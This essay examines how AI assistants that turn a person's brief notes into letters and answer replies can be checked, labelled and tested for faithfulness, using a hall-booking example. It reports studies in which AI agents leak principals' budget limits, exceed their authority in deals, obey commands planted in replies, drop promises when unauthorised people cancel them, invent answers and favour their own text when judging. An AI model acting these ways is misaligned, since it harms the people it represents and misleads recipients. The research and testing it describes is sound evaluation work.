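### Why expansion needs a different test

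The strict rule for summaries counts anything that isn't in the source as an extrinsic error. An expansion has to add to its source, so almost any polite letter would fail this rule because it contains phrases like "I hope you're well."

The strict rule can be unfair even to summaries. Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026), in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, compared human summaries with those of five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. People rated the human summaries as more faithful overall. But on one of the five datasets, which asked for accessible accounts of scientific papers, the human summaries scored below the models' average when the researchers checked claims only against the source. Their scores recovered when the check also used outside knowledge, because human writers often add true context on purpose. Outside knowledge can't show whether Ana wants the 21st, so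 it can't settle what belongs in her letter.

A closer precedent is data-to-text generation, in which a model turns structured data into prose. In *ToTTo* (2020), the model receives a Wikipedia table with some cells highlighted and writes a sentence about them. If the highlighted cells in an actor's list of awards give a year, a film and a prize, the model must mention all three and will need the actor's name from the page title. The highlighted cells are like the principal's notes, and the rest of the table and the title are like the record.

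*Handling Divergent Reference Texts when Evaluating Table-to-Text Generation* (2019) introduced PARENT, a measure for such tasks. It combines *precision* (how much of the generated text has support) with *recall* (how much of the required content the text includes). People often add information that isn't in the table when they write about it, so PARENT accepts support from either the table or the human-written reference. ToTTo's version measures recall against the highlighted cells only. This is close to what checking a letter requires, because the AI must express the notes but doesn't have to mention everything in the record.

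The comparison also shows how poor notes cause errors. According to *Improving Factual Accuracy of Neural Table-to-Text Output by Addressing Input Problems* (2024), ToTTo's inputs are often faulty, and sometimes nobody highlighted the cells that the sentence was supposed to describe. The new date missing from Ana's notes is a similar gap, and a better writing model could fill it correctly only by luck.

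The analogy doesn't account for privacy. Every cell in a Wikipedia table is public, so a data-to-text measure can safely reward any statement the table supports. The same measure would reward a message that mentions Ana's hospital visit, because her calendar supports it, even though she may want to keep the visit private.

The AI should run two checks. In the *coverage* check, it goes through the notes and finds the words in the letter that express each one. Private instructions, such as "max 4k", should have no match. In the *support* check, it goes through the letter and decides whether each statement is based on the notes, the record, convention or nothing. If a statement is based only on the record, the AI must also have authority to include it. The FACTS Grounding benchmark uses a similar order. According to the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, it first tests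 whether a response properly addresses the request and then whether the source fully supports it.

### Twelve statements to Marco

Suppose the AI has drafted this reply:

> Hi Marco,
>
> I hope you're well. You asked whether I'm still coming on the 14th. I'm afraid I can't make it, as I have a hospital appointment that day. I'd still like to hire the hall, so I'll need a different date. I'll take the 21st. If it's gone, which other dates do you have? And what would you charge?
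>
> I'm sorry about last time. It was my fault.
>
> Thanks for your patience,
> Ana

The letter passes the coverage check because it expresses all three notes meant for Marco and keeps the €4,000 limit private. The support check compares each statement in the letter with Ana's notes and the message from Marco that she is answering. Questions and apologies count as statements here, but the greeting and signature don't.

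| Statement | Basis | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| I hope you're well | Convention | Courtesy |
| You asked whether I'm still coming | Marco's message | Supported |
| I can't make the 14th | Notes | Supported |
| I have a hospital appointment | Calendar only | Unsupported |
| I'd still like to hire the hall | Notes | Supported |
| I'll need a different date | Implied by the notes | Supported |
| I'll take the 21st | Nothing; the calendar shows only that she is free | Unsupported |
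| Which other dates do you have? | Implied by the notes | Supported |
| What would you charge? | Implied by the notes | Supported |
| I'm sorry about last time | Notes | Supported |
| It was my fault | Nothing | Unsupported |
| Thanks for your patience | Convention | Courtesy |

Seven of the 12 statements have support, so the raw score is 7/12, or 58%. Courtesies don't need support, and without them the score is 7/10, or 70%.

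Neither figure measures how serious the errors are. The letter would get the same scores if its three unsupported statements were harmless. Instead, Ana may have to cancel on Marco again, he has learned something about her health that she can't take back, and he has a written admission he could use to seek money for whatever happened last time. Her notes did include "I'm sorry about last time", but people often apologise without accepting all the blame.

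The score can also rise without the letter getting better. If the AI gives the checker Ana's calendar as part of the source, the hospital appointment counts as supported. The raw score rises to 67%, and the score without courtesies rises to 80%, but the letter is just as intrusive. If the AI instead said each of the seven supported things twice, the raw score would be 14/19, or 74%.

A better rule is to allow courtesies but hold the letter if it contains any unauthorised fact, stance, commitment or disclosure. The AI can then delete or soften the statement and run both checks again. It needs to repeat the coverage check because a deletion might remove something Ana asked for.

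This rule depends on the checker's accuracy. Averaged over the 11 datasets, GauntletScore catches 77.2% of unsupported statements and accepts 81.9% of supported ones. If those rates applied to this letter and the errors were independent, it would catch all three unsupported statements only 46% of the time (0.772³) and wrongly flag at least one of the seven supported ones about 75% of the time (1 − 0.819⁷). Both assumptions are rough, and statements in a short letter may be easier to check than those in the benchmark. Still, a letter that passes the check could contain unsupported statements.

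### What a claim checker misses

A check that looks only at what the letter contains will miss **omissions**. *FActScore* measures precision, not recall, so a letter consisting of "I can't do the 14th" would score 100%, though Marco would reasonably assume from it that Ana no longer wanted the hall. The coverage check should catch this, but it won't catch a missing qualification that Ana left out of her notes because she thought it was too obvious. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) treats half-truths, in which hidden context defeats an apparently supported claim, as a separate problem that its claim-matching method doesn't solve.

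**Implicature** is what a reader infers beyond the literal words. If the AI asked "What would you charge *this* time?", Marco might infer that Ana thought the last price was too high. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal fact-checking methods, notes that a logically sound claim can still mislead through implicature, and that splitting a text into separate claims may preserve their truth but lose what they imply together. A checker that reads only the separate claims could miss the hint about the price, so it should also read the whole letter.

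**Speech acts** are things people do with words, such as apologising, offering or promising. Checkers built for factual text may skip them. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) includes instructions that let a model return "No verifiable claim" for a sentence, which is sensible for an encyclopedia article but could let a promise through unchecked. A checker might also mistake a commitment for a factual statement. If Ana's message says "I can do the 21st", the checker might only confirm that her diary shows she is free, but the owner of a hall could easily read the sentence as an acceptance. For letters, the software should extract promises, offers, admissions and requests separately and check that the person authorised each one.

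Strength of feeling can disappear when software converts opinions into checkable facts. The instructions in *TriQua* (2026) turn "Critics described the movie as thrilling" into the fact that critics expressed a positive view. The same method would turn "I'm desperate to have the hall" into "Ana has a positive view of the hall", which her notes support. The stance preservation rate would be a better model for this check because it tests how strongly someone holds a position.

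Even people find certainty hard to judge. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, asked five models to rewrite sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports. Rewriting changed the expressed certainty in up to 75% of cases, and most models raised it 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. But when 129 people judged which of two versions sounded more certain, their agreement was only about 0.25. An AI judge that compared the two versions side by side matched the group's average opinion better than the typical person did, while older tools that scored each text separately often missed the difference. So an AI checking its finished message should probably put a note like "maybe next yr" beside the finished sentence and ask which sounds more definite.

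**Emphasis** depends on order and proportion. If the letter opened with two paragraphs of apology and mentioned the 14th at the end, the notes could support every statement, but Marco would misunderstand why Ana was writing. The AI can compare the order and length of each part with the notes, but this check is crude because people don't always put the most important note first.

### When the same model writes and checks

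The simplest option is to have the model that wrote the message check it. One risk is that models tend to favour their own text. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), several models ranked answers to medical questions, including their own. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other judges did, and quality didn't explain the difference. A different company's model may be safer than a related one. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) tested models that work with images and found signs of favouritism in nine of 12 pairings within the Qwen family.

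Both studies measured preferences between answers, so they are only indirect evidence about whether a model would approve an unsupported sentence of its own. A more basic problem is that the model may repeat its mistake when it checks the message. If it took "max 4k" as a message for Marco while writing, it will probably read the note the same way while checking and judge that it was right to include it. Starting a new session removes the earlier reasoning but not the tendency to misread. The AI should also withhold its log from the checker at first, since a plausible explanation for the 21st could persuade the checker to accept it.

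A second model helps most if it makes different mistakes. Astra and Jev disagreed on 15.2% of the statements in Do Rosario and Atef's test, and each was often right where the other was wrong. In GauntletScore, when two models both confidently accepted a statement, they were right 98.7% of the time, but they did this for only a fifth of the statements. An assistant could accept those statements and check the rest more carefully. Requiring both models to approve every sentence would make letters safer but shorter, because the AI would delete more good sentences.

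Some checks don't need a language model. *SoK* describes a system that compares financial claims with company filings and uses a logic solver to test the arithmetic. The system accepted none of 600 incorrect claims, while the alternatives accepted between 6 and 92. Ana's assistant could use a much simpler program to list every date and sum in the letter and compare them with her notes. The program would have flagged the 21st but missed "It was my fault".

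## Labelling the message and answering replies

Even a letter that passes every check reaches Marco with Ana's name at the bottom, so he'll assume that she wrote it or at least read it. A label can correct that assumption, and it matters more once he replies, because Ana is still out of reach and his questions will go beyond her four notes.

### Three ways to label a letter

Ana's AI could send the letter with no label, a general label such as "Written with AI", or a specific one such as "Ana's AI assistant wrote this from her brief notes. She hasn't read it yet." Marco could reasonably draw different conclusions from each.

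| Label | Facts | Feelings | Promises |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | Ana vouches for them | Ana chose these words | Ana has decided, so he can plan around them |
| General | Ana may or may not have checked them | The words may be hers or the AI's | Probably hers, since people usually read what they send |
| Specific | The main points probably come from Ana, but details could be wrong | Ana may have wanted to express them, but the wording isn't hers | He should check with her before relying on them |

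The general label is hard to interpret because it covers both a letter in which an AI corrected a comma and a letter that Ana has never seen. Röttger and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi in which people distrusted headlines labelled as AI-generated because they assumed full automation. If Marco assumes the same, he'll give Ana too little credit for a letter she wrote and had an AI proofread. If he assumes she approved a letter she never saw, he'll trust promises she doesn't know about. The caption on Imran Khan's speech had the same problem because it mentioned his notes but not whether he had approved the result.

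With a specific label, the AI can also write in the third person: "Ana can't do the 14th, but she'd still like to hire the hall. She asked me to say she's sorry about last time." Marco then knows that the apology was Ana's idea. The third person suits a hall booking, though it would sound stiff in a letter to a close friend.

A label can reveal too much. With "Ana is away until Friday with no phone signal", someone she may barely know learns that her home could be empty. "She hasn't read it yet" is enough. A label also doesn't make it safe for the AI to guess, because Marco can't tell which sentences are guesses.

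### How labels affect trust

Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication*, had 280 people read a message from John, a fictional friend who had worked with them on a neighbourhood event. John thanked them, apologised, bragged or blamed them. About half of the participants also saw a label saying that parts of the message "were written with the help of AI". They rated John's warmth from 1 to 7:

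| Message | No label | AI label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Thanks | 5.59 | 4.76 |
| Apology | 5.83 | 4.75 |
| Bragging | 4.08 | 4.31 |
| Blame | 4.08 | 4.22 |

The label clearly lowered people's opinion of John when he was being nice. The small increases for bragging and blame could be chance, but they suggest that people treat a labelled message as weaker evidence of what the sender is like, rather than simply thinking worse of anyone who uses AI. In a smaller study, 119 people rated how likely a warm person and a cold person were to write as John did. The researchers divided the warm person's rating by the sum of the two, so a score of 0.5 means the message doesn't help tell warm people from cold ones. The apology scored 0.75 without a label and 0.50 with one.

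Marco would therefore probably accept the news about the 14th but discount the apology. Some discounting is fair, because if a real John sent an AI's apology unlabelled, his friend would give him credit for words he hadn't chosen.

In *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship*, Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues (2025) asked 261 people in Japan to rate the writers of various texts. They then told participants that anywhere from 0% to 100% of each text came from AI, highlighted those sentences, and asked for new ratings. GPT-4o had written all the texts. The larger the supposed AI share, the further the ratings fell. On questions about how caring the writer seemed, ratings on a seven-point scale fell about half a point more per question for personal messages, such as a thank-you letter or a note to a friend in hospital, than for descriptive texts, such as an encyclopedia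 entry. Readers who knew more about AI were more tolerant.

The drops may be exaggerated, because asking people to rate the same text before and after a disclosure hints that their answers should change. But the pattern fits research, cited in *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI* (2026), that found users of AI writing tools thought them acceptable for formal messages but inauthentic for messages to people they are close to.

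Neither experiment tested a label saying that the sender hadn't read the message. One reader in Nakano and colleagues' study complained that it was "unclear whether the author has actually verified" the information. Such a label would confirm that fear, so it might reduce Marco's trust in Ana more than a general label would, or it might reduce it less if he appreciates knowing what to double-check.

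### When the law requires a label

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission opens consultation on draft guidelines for AI transparency obligations* explains that the article has separate rules for providers, which supply AI systems, and deployers, which use them. Providers must tell people when they are interacting with an AI and add machine-readable marks to its output. Deployers must label deepfakes and AI-generated publications on matters of public interest.

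Ana probably has no duty to label her letter to Marco, because it isn't a publication and the Act doesn't count someone using AI for personal, non-professional purposes as a deployer. A company that published an AI-expanded speech about energy policy could have that duty. The Act exempts text if a person has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility for it, so the company would lose the exemption if it sent the speech out unread.

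The provider's duty is more relevant once Marco exchanges messages with the AI, because he is then interacting with it. It is less clear how the duty applies to a single letter. The European Commission published guidelines in July, which the law firm CMS (2026) notes are non-binding. According to Mishcon de Reya's *What the EU's final AI transparency guidelines mean for providers and deployers* (2026), they include specific wording on AI agents. Providers of older systems had until 2 December to add the machine-readable marks. Those marks help software detect AI text, but Marco can't use them to find out whether Ana read the letter.

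### The case against labelling

Labels can stigmatise people who depend on AI to write. In Khadpe and colleagues' experiment, the label lowered John's perceived competence from 4.70 to 4.09 out of 7. When asked why he had used AI, participants most often guessed that he needed help finding the words. Someone who has dyslexia or types with their eyes would give that impression with every labelled message, and might also reveal a disability they'd rather keep private.

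Labels also put honest senders at a disadvantage. Nakano and colleagues note that readers are increasingly unable to recognise AI text, so a sender who doesn't disclose it usually keeps full credit. A label could even become an excuse, since Hohenstein and Jung found that AI involvement reduces blame.

These are good reasons not to label every use of AI, but weaker reasons not to label a message that the principal hasn't read. A person who approves a reply that AI phrased has adopted the words, much like a politician with a speechwriter, and shouldn't need a label. The label on an unread message doesn't have to mention AI. Doctors and executives have long marked letters "dictated but not read", so recipients know to query anything odd without being told how the sender writes. That wording would no longer be enough if Marco replied and the AI answered him, because he'd think he was talking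 to Ana.

Some people can't review their messages because of a disability, so they would need the label every time. With people they write to regularly, they could instead explain the arrangement once. A stranger who is about to spend money based on a message still needs to know that the sender hasn't reviewed it, though this will sometimes be unfair to the sender.

On balance, the AI should label a message Ana hasn't read when the recipient may rely on its facts or promises. This also fits the rule in Claude's constitution against deceiving third parties. The AI can skip the label on a routine birthday greeting. If a label would ruin the message, as it might with a condolence letter, the AI should usually wait for Ana to read it before sending it.

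### When Marco writes back

Suppose Ana's letter went out with the specific label, and Marco answers the same day:

> No problem. The 21st is free, and it's €3,500 if you confirm today. How many people are coming? The cleaning cost me €200 last time. Can you cover that? And what's your budget, in case I can add the garden?

Here, Ana's notes show only that she still wants the hall and that €3,500 is within her limit. For everything else, the AI can say that it doesn't know, give a provisional answer, or wait.

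If neither Ana's notes nor the record gives the number of guests, the AI should say it doesn't know. If Ana has invited 60 people, the AI could say "about 60, but Ana would need to confirm". Hall owners need a rough number to quote a price, so her wish to book arguably implies permission to give one.

The date also calls for a provisional answer. Now that Marco has proposed the 21st himself, ignoring it would be unhelpful, but the low price doesn't give the AI permission to accept it. The €200 should wait for Ana, since even "that sounds fair" could be taken as an admission. The AI could send this:

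> I'm Ana's AI assistant. She still wants the hall, but only she can confirm the 21st, and I can't reach her today. Please don't turn anyone else away for her. I don't have a guest number yet. I'll leave your question about the cleaning for her, and I can't discuss her budget.

This reply would be much harder to write without a label. A woman who can't say how many people are coming to her own party, or whether she's free on the 21st, sounds evasive, so an unlabelled AI is under pressure to invent an answer.

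Ana might lose the €3,500 price by waiting. If she does, and she would have been happy with the 21st, waiting will have cost her money. She could reduce that risk next time by leaving a list of acceptable dates.

### What to reveal in a reply

Marco's question about the budget is friendly, but an honest answer could cost Ana €500. In *Loyal Agents*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) separate information the task requires from information the other side could exploit. Ana has to reveal that she wants the hall, but Marco could exploit her limit or, say, the fact that every other hall in town is full.

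They measure leakage by giving the agent's reply to a second AI, which doesn't know the principal's secrets and tries to work them out. Each secret has a weight from 1 to 3 for how damaging it is, and a score from 0 to 1 for how much of it the reply gives away. Suppose Ana's limit has weight 3, the lack of other halls weight 2, and her hospital visit weight 1. A reply that states the limit outright, hints at the lack of other halls (0.33) and keeps the visit private has a leakage of

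(3 × 1 + 2 × 0.33 + 1 × 0) / (3 + 2 + 1) = 0.61

The second AI catches hints that a search for the figure "4,000" would miss. In the researchers' tests, average leakage was 11% for Claude Opus 4.8, 19% for GPT-5.5 and 37% for the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. Training reduced Llama's leakage to about 6% and made it slightly better at the job, so it leaked less without becoming less helpful. Prompting was less dependable. An instruction to be loyal cut Llama's leakage to 19% but didn't reduce Opus's, which was 12%.

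Most of the trained models' remaining leaks came from over-elaboration, where an agent making a legitimate request added a supporting fact nobody had asked for. An AI that writes "Ana can't do the 14th *because of a hospital appointment*" makes the same mistake.

Withholding information is different from lying. The researchers told their agents to be truthful, and a check of 500 replies per model found false or misleading statements in at most 3.1%. The rates were similar before and after training. The researchers also excluded cases where the law requires disclosure. If Ana has invited 90 people and the hall's fire limit is 80, Marco needs to know before he accepts the booking, even if telling him raises the price or loses Ana the hall.

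### Deals that break the principal's instructions

*Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) shows why a deal is poor evidence of faithful representation, even though an AI that simply accepted the 21st for €3,500 would appear to have done well. In the paper's test, SovereignNegotiation-Bench, agents negotiate refunds, bills, deposits and private sales for a simulated principal. The principal sets a limit, marks some offers as needing approval, and answers whenever the agent asks. The other side follows a script that exploits anything the agent reveals.

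Liu counts an episode as a *faithful success* if the agent reaches the right outcome, which is sometimes no deal, without breaking the limit, exceeding its authority or revealing private information. The 17 models he tested succeeded in 6% to 75% of episodes. A simple rule-based program succeeded in 92%, though he wrote it with inside knowledge of the scenarios. Of the 13,755 agreements the models reached, 48% involved at least one breach. The share was 18% for the best model and 96% for the worst.

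Models that closed more deals also tended to represent their principals better, so the deal rate is a reasonable way to rank them. But Ana can't tell from it whether her own deal was bad.

Sixteen of the 17 models revealed the principal's limit more often than they broke it. One, negotiating a credit on an internet bill, asked for $165 but added that the client would complain if they couldn't agree "at or above $145", and got exactly $145. Liu also measured the effect of such a sentence on the deal. If Ana's limit is €4,000 and the best price available is €3,000, a deal at €3,300 captures (4,000 − 3,300) / (4,000 − 3,000) = 0.7 of the possible saving. His rule-based program averaged 0.70. When he added one sentence stating the limit, its average fell to zero, though Marco might not take such full advantage of knowing Ana's limit.

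Replies can also contain instructions for the AI. When the other side's message included a planted command, such as a fake compliance check asking for a passport number, models obeyed it in 5% to 57% of cases. The AI should treat a reply as information about what the sender wants, never as orders.

Liu tested only open-weight models, mostly with reasoning switched off, so the leading commercial models might do better. But his principals were always available, unlike Ana. His main score also doesn't count false claims made to the other side, so an agent that invented a guest number could still be rated faithful.

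### Keeping track of promises

A longer exchange with Marco will produce promises, such as "I'll send the guest number on Friday". Suppose Ana's sister tells the AI on Thursday not to send it. The promise is owed to Marco, so the sister can't cancel it. Ana can tell the AI not to send the number, but only Marco can release her from the promise, and the AI should tell him the number isn't coming.

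Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, tested this in a simulated workplace chat. An assistant promised a colleague, Alice, that it would do something later, such as book a room once an agenda was final. Someone then tried to cancel the request. Under the researchers' rule, only Alice, a person she had named or someone authorised by company policy could cancel it, so a manager couldn't unless the policy allowed it.

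Without a stated policy, the larger models dropped promises too easily. GPT-6.1 Sol did so after 83% of direct cancellations by an unauthorised colleague, usually without asking Alice. By contrast, when Alice herself cancelled, the smaller Qwen3.5-9B usually acknowledged the message but still went ahead in 69% of runs. Yao, Zou and Hawkins (2026), in *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, similarly found that pairs of negotiating models lost track of commitments over several turns.

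A written list of promises helped, but only together with a rule about who could cancel them. When Alice or the person she had named cancelled a promise, Qwen3.5-9B still carried it out in 67% of runs without the list and 6% with the list alone. But the models also recorded cancellations by people who had no right to cancel in 42% to 85% of runs. Adding a one-paragraph policy to the list raised GPT-6 Luna's accuracy to 83%, compared with 49% for the policy alone. Ana's AI could extend the log it keeps for each letter to show who is owed what, whether the promise still stands, and who changed it.

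### Interviewing the sender first

Rafi, Krishnamurthy and Balu (2025), in *Trustworthy LLM-Mediated Communication*, complain that senders use AI to expand a few points into prose and recipients use AI to condense it again. They propose replacing the long letter with a system called LAAC ("LLM as a Communicator"). One AI agent interviews the sender, and a second turns the transcript into a structured record, which the sender reviews. A third agent then answers the recipient's questions from that record.

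This fits the problem of replies well, because the interviewer could ask Ana about dates, guests and the cleaning bill before she left. The system also has a definite source to check answers against. But early results from a version built for academic papers are discouraging. In a test on five published papers, the record captured the main contributions with 85–90% accuracy but methods and statistics with only 60–70%. A result like "94.3% accuracy" could become "high accuracy", much as Ana's "max 4k" might become "has a reasonable budget". When the researchers processed one interview ten times, a limitation the author had mentioned appeared in only seven of the records.

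The answering agent correctly answered 82% of the questions that the record covered. When the record didn't contain the answer, the agent made one up 31% of the time. These figures are rough because the researchers used only 50 questions in total, but Ana's AI must avoid inventing an answer in this way when Marco asks how many people are coming.

LAAC also takes the sender much more work than writing four notes. Ana would have to sit through an interview and check the record, which might be worthwhile for a wedding or a grant application but is a lot of work for one hall booking. Marco also wouldn't think to ask a record whether Ana is sorry about last time. She would still need to send him a short message with the apology and the news about the 14th, though the record could answer his questions.

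## Testing whether a system represents people faithfully

Before a system sends messages that nobody has reviewed, someone has to test it on many people and many messages, because checking one letter can't show how often it will misrepresent people. The history of a method for helping non-speaking people type shows how badly things can go wrong without such a test.

### Whose words were they?

In *facilitated communication*, a helper supports the hand, wrist, elbow or shoulder of a non-speaking person, often someone with autism, while they point to letters or type. The method reached the United States around 1990. Supporters said it revealed literacy that nobody had noticed, and some typists were soon producing full sentences and having long conversations.

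Staff at the O.D. Heck Developmental Center in Schenectady, New York, took up facilitated communication in 1991 and wanted to prove that it worked. For *An Experimental Assessment of Facilitated Communication* (1993), Wheeler, Jacobson and colleagues chose the centre's 12 most competent typists and nine helpers who firmly believed in the method. They put a screen between typist and helper, showed them pictures of everyday objects, and asked the typists to name what they saw.

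| What each person saw | Physical support | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Typist saw a picture, helper saw nothing | Yes | No correct names |
| Typist saw a picture | No | No correct names |
| Both saw the same picture | Yes | Some correct names |
| Each saw a different picture | Yes | The only correct names were for the helper's picture |

According to *Do Critics of FC “Presume Lack of Competence”?*, a post on a website critical of facilitated communication (FC), none of 180 trials produced a clear correct answer to the typist's own card. That total presumably excludes trials in which the typist and facilitator saw matching pictures, because Saloviita, Leppänen and Ojalammi report in *Authorship in Facilitated Communication* that pairs could name those pictures.

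The trials in which the typist and helper see different pictures are the most informative. Supporters have suggested that a typist who fails when the helper sees nothing might be nervous or have trouble finding words. Neither explains why a pair would correctly name a picture that only the helper had seen.

The helpers acted in good faith and didn't realize how much they were steering the typing. The results devastated them. Helpers' impressions were also unreliable in another experiment, in which Eberlin, McConnachie and colleagues (1993) tested 21 people before and after 20 hours of training. Some helpers reported seeing new abilities during the training sessions, but nobody showed any unexpected literacy when the helper couldn't see or hear the questions.

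*Facilitated Communication* (2018), by the American Speech-Language-Hearing Association (ASHA), calls the method "a discredited technique that should not be used" and links it to false allegations of sexual abuse. The American Association on Intellectual and Developmental Disabilities doesn't support it either, and readopted its position, *Facilitated Communication and Rapid Prompting Method*, in May 2026. Some disabled people's groups disagree. The Autistic Self Advocacy Network called ASHA's position "disrespectful and dehumanizing" because it presumes that none of the words belong to the person typing.

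In newer versions, the helper holds a letter board instead of the typist's arm. *Systematic Review of Authorship in Rapid Prompting Method, Spelling to Communicate* (2026), by Ralf Schlosser and colleagues, looked for studies that could show who writes these messages and found none that met its criteria. The search covered 5,856 publications, according to The Transmitter's *Still no proof for facilitated spelling methods*. The psychologist Vikram Jaswal objects that the criteria excluded other evidence, such as eye tracking. Advocates argue that blinded tests are unethical and make typists anxious. ASHA's *Comments on the IACC Strategic Plan, 2026–2028* (2026), a letter to a US federal autism panel, cites the review as research that failed to demonstrate authorship. But the review found no adequate tests, so these versions are unproven rather than disproved.

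People can also misread a test's results. KFF Health News' *MAHA's Treatments for Autism* describes a popular podcast, *The Telepathy Tapes*, whose host showed things to typists and helpers. The typists spelled out what the helpers had seen, as in the Schenectady test, but the podcast presented this as telepathy.

A distinctive style doesn't settle the question either. Nicoli, Pavon and colleagues (2023), in *Individuals with developmental disabilities make their own stylistic contributions to text*, analysed years of typing by 17 people at two Italian centres. They detected a typist's own style alongside the helper's, which suggests that the typists contributed to the text. But they acknowledge that such an analysis can't show whose thoughts the text expresses.

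So fluent, plausible text from a sincere helper doesn't show whose message it is. The comparison with AI is imperfect, because Ana's notes do reach her assistant and she could have written to Marco herself. But testers can adapt the mismatched-picture test by giving the AI notes that contradict what it would otherwise write. If Ana has praised the hall in ten emails and her notes say she no longer wants it, the letter should turn the hall down.

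### Asking principals to mark every sentence

The most direct test is to show principals the finished message and have them mark each sentence as *mine* (it says what they meant), *acceptable* (they didn't ask for it but don't mind it) or *disowned* (they wouldn't have wanted it sent). They should also say what is missing, because marking sentences doesn't reveal omissions.

The main result should be the share of messages with at least one disowned sentence, rather than the share of all sentences disowned, because one false promise in a 12-sentence letter would be only 8% of its sentences. Testers should also report sentences rated "mine" and "acceptable" separately, because a system whose sentences are mostly "acceptable" may be writing pleasant letters that have little to do with the notes.

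People disown sentences for different reasons, though, so testers need to ask why. Ana might reject "Warmest wishes" because she never writes it and "I'll take the 21st" because it could cost her money. People may also claim sentences they never intended, which is a more serious weakness.

### Changing one note

Testers can also change a single note, run the system again, and compare the results. If "can't do the 14th" becomes "can't do the 15th", only the date in Ana's letter should change. If "max 4k" becomes "max 3k", nothing should change, because Marco was never supposed to see the limit. If the letter sounds keener on the hall when the limit is higher, it is leaking information about the limit, even if it never mentions a sum.

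Testers can change part of the notes and measure how often the matching content in the speech changes as it should, and how often unrelated content changes too. They should compare facts, stances, commitments and disclosures rather than exact words, because a model may phrase the same notes differently each time. They also need pairs of runs with identical notes to see how much the content changes by chance.

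When Zhang and colleagues varied their tasks, they rewrote only the materials each change affected and had the new task reviewed against the original. Letters need the same kind of review because some changes should affect several sentences. For example, if Ana no longer wants the hall, the letter should also drop the question about other dates.

A system that turns every mild opinion into a strong one can pass this test and still be unfaithful. When the note changes from "quite like the hall" to "quite dislike the hall", the system's speech will change from adoration to contempt.

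### Asking recipients what they understood

Principals know what they meant, which makes it hard for them to notice what a letter implies to somebody else. Testers should therefore give the letter to people who haven't seen the notes and ask what they would conclude in Marco's place:

- Does Ana still want the hall, and how much?
- Has she agreed to a date?
- Has she accepted blame for last time?
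- Would you now turn another customer away?

Ana answers the same questions about herself. Testers can then measure how far readers misjudge the strength of her views, and how often they think she has made a promise when she hasn't. The readers should be human, because some of the distortion that Liu and colleagues measured probably came from the model that read the arguments.

Readers misunderstand letters that people write without any help, so a mismatch isn't always the system's fault. Ana could write some of the letters herself, which would show how often readers misunderstand her without the system. Strangers don't share Marco's history with her, so they may take "sorry about last time" more seriously than he would. Several people should read each letter, and testers should decide in advance how many of them have to read a statement as a promise before it counts as one.

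### Running the same notes repeatedly

Given the same notes, a model can write a careful letter in one run and wrongly promise the 21st in another. If it makes that mistake in 5% of runs, a single test run has a 95% chance of missing it. Twenty runs have a 64% chance of catching it (1 − 0.95²⁰), and it takes 59 runs to reach 95%.

Rafi and colleagues propose repeating runs with different random seeds and temperature settings, which control how much a model's output varies. For a product on sale, it makes more sense to test with the settings customers will get. The measure is how often the decision, commitments or disclosures differ between runs. Differences in phrasing don't matter much.

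However, a system that reveals Ana's hospital visit in all 59 runs is consistent but unfaithful. Also, 59 letters from one set of notes provide a lot of evidence about how the system handles those notes, but very little about how it will treat anyone else.

### Reducing real messages to notes

The last test starts with messages that principals wrote themselves. Someone reduces each message to brief notes, the system expands the notes, and testers compare the result with the original. They can count the original points that survived and the points that were added, much as Rafi and colleagues do for interviews. Because the principal wrote the original without AI, it shows what they chose to say, and politeness about a machine's draft can't affect it.

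Testers must first remove the original letter and any replies from the record, or the system may find the letter and copy it. Getting realistic notes is harder, because a person who has just read the complete letter will probably write tidier notes than Ana would while packing a suitcase. It is better to have principals write the notes themselves, with a word limit and little time.

A difference from the original isn't necessarily a fault. If Ana's old letter contained a joke about the hall's curtains, no assistant could have recovered it from "still want the hall". If she had mentioned her hospital visit there but not in the notes, the assistant would be right to leave it out.

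### Comparing the system with a human ghostwriter

Any writer who gets four notes will have to guess, so testers need to know how well a person does. They can give a professional ghostwriter the same notes and record as the AI, forbid questions, and mix the ghostwriter's letters with the AI's so that principals and recipients don't know who wrote which. The ghostwriter mustn't use AI, because the comparison is meant to measure how well a person does without it.

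The choice of ghostwriter affects what the comparison shows. A stranger's mistakes show how hard the notes are to expand faithfully, while comparing the system with an assistant who has worked for Ana for ten years shows what she would give up by switching to software. Most principals have no such assistant, so their more realistic alternative is a stranger or their own hurried email.

Matching a human ghostwriter's accuracy isn't enough to justify letting a system send messages that the person hasn't read. A ghostwriter who makes a false promise in one letter out of 50 can learn from the first complaint. A faulty system could make the same false promise for thousands of people before anybody connects their complaints.

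### How much 300 messages can prove

Suppose a developer recruits 60 principals, and each supplies notes for five messages they really need to send. Before the test starts, the developer defines a *serious fault* as a wrong decision, an unauthorised commitment or admission, a disclosure the principal didn't want, or the omission of something the recipient had to know. The system then writes all 300 messages, and the testers find no serious faults in them.

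This doesn't show that the fault rate is zero. If the true rate is *p* and the messages are independent, the chance of seeing no faults in *n* messages is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

The bound is therefore about 1%. A handy shortcut is to divide 3 by the number of messages.

But five messages from one person aren't independent. If the system misunderstands Ana's abbreviations once, it will probably do so again. Statisticians describe this with the within-person correlation, ρ, which is 0 if one fault tells you nothing about the same person's other messages and 1 if all their messages succeed or fail together. With *m* messages per person, the effective sample size is

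*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ)

If ρ is 0.2, the effective sample size is 300 / (1 + 4 × 0.2) ≈ 167, and the upper bound rises to 1 − 0.05^(1/167), or about 1.8%. An assistant that sends 10,000 messages a day could then produce up to about 180 serious faults a day and still be consistent with a test that found none.

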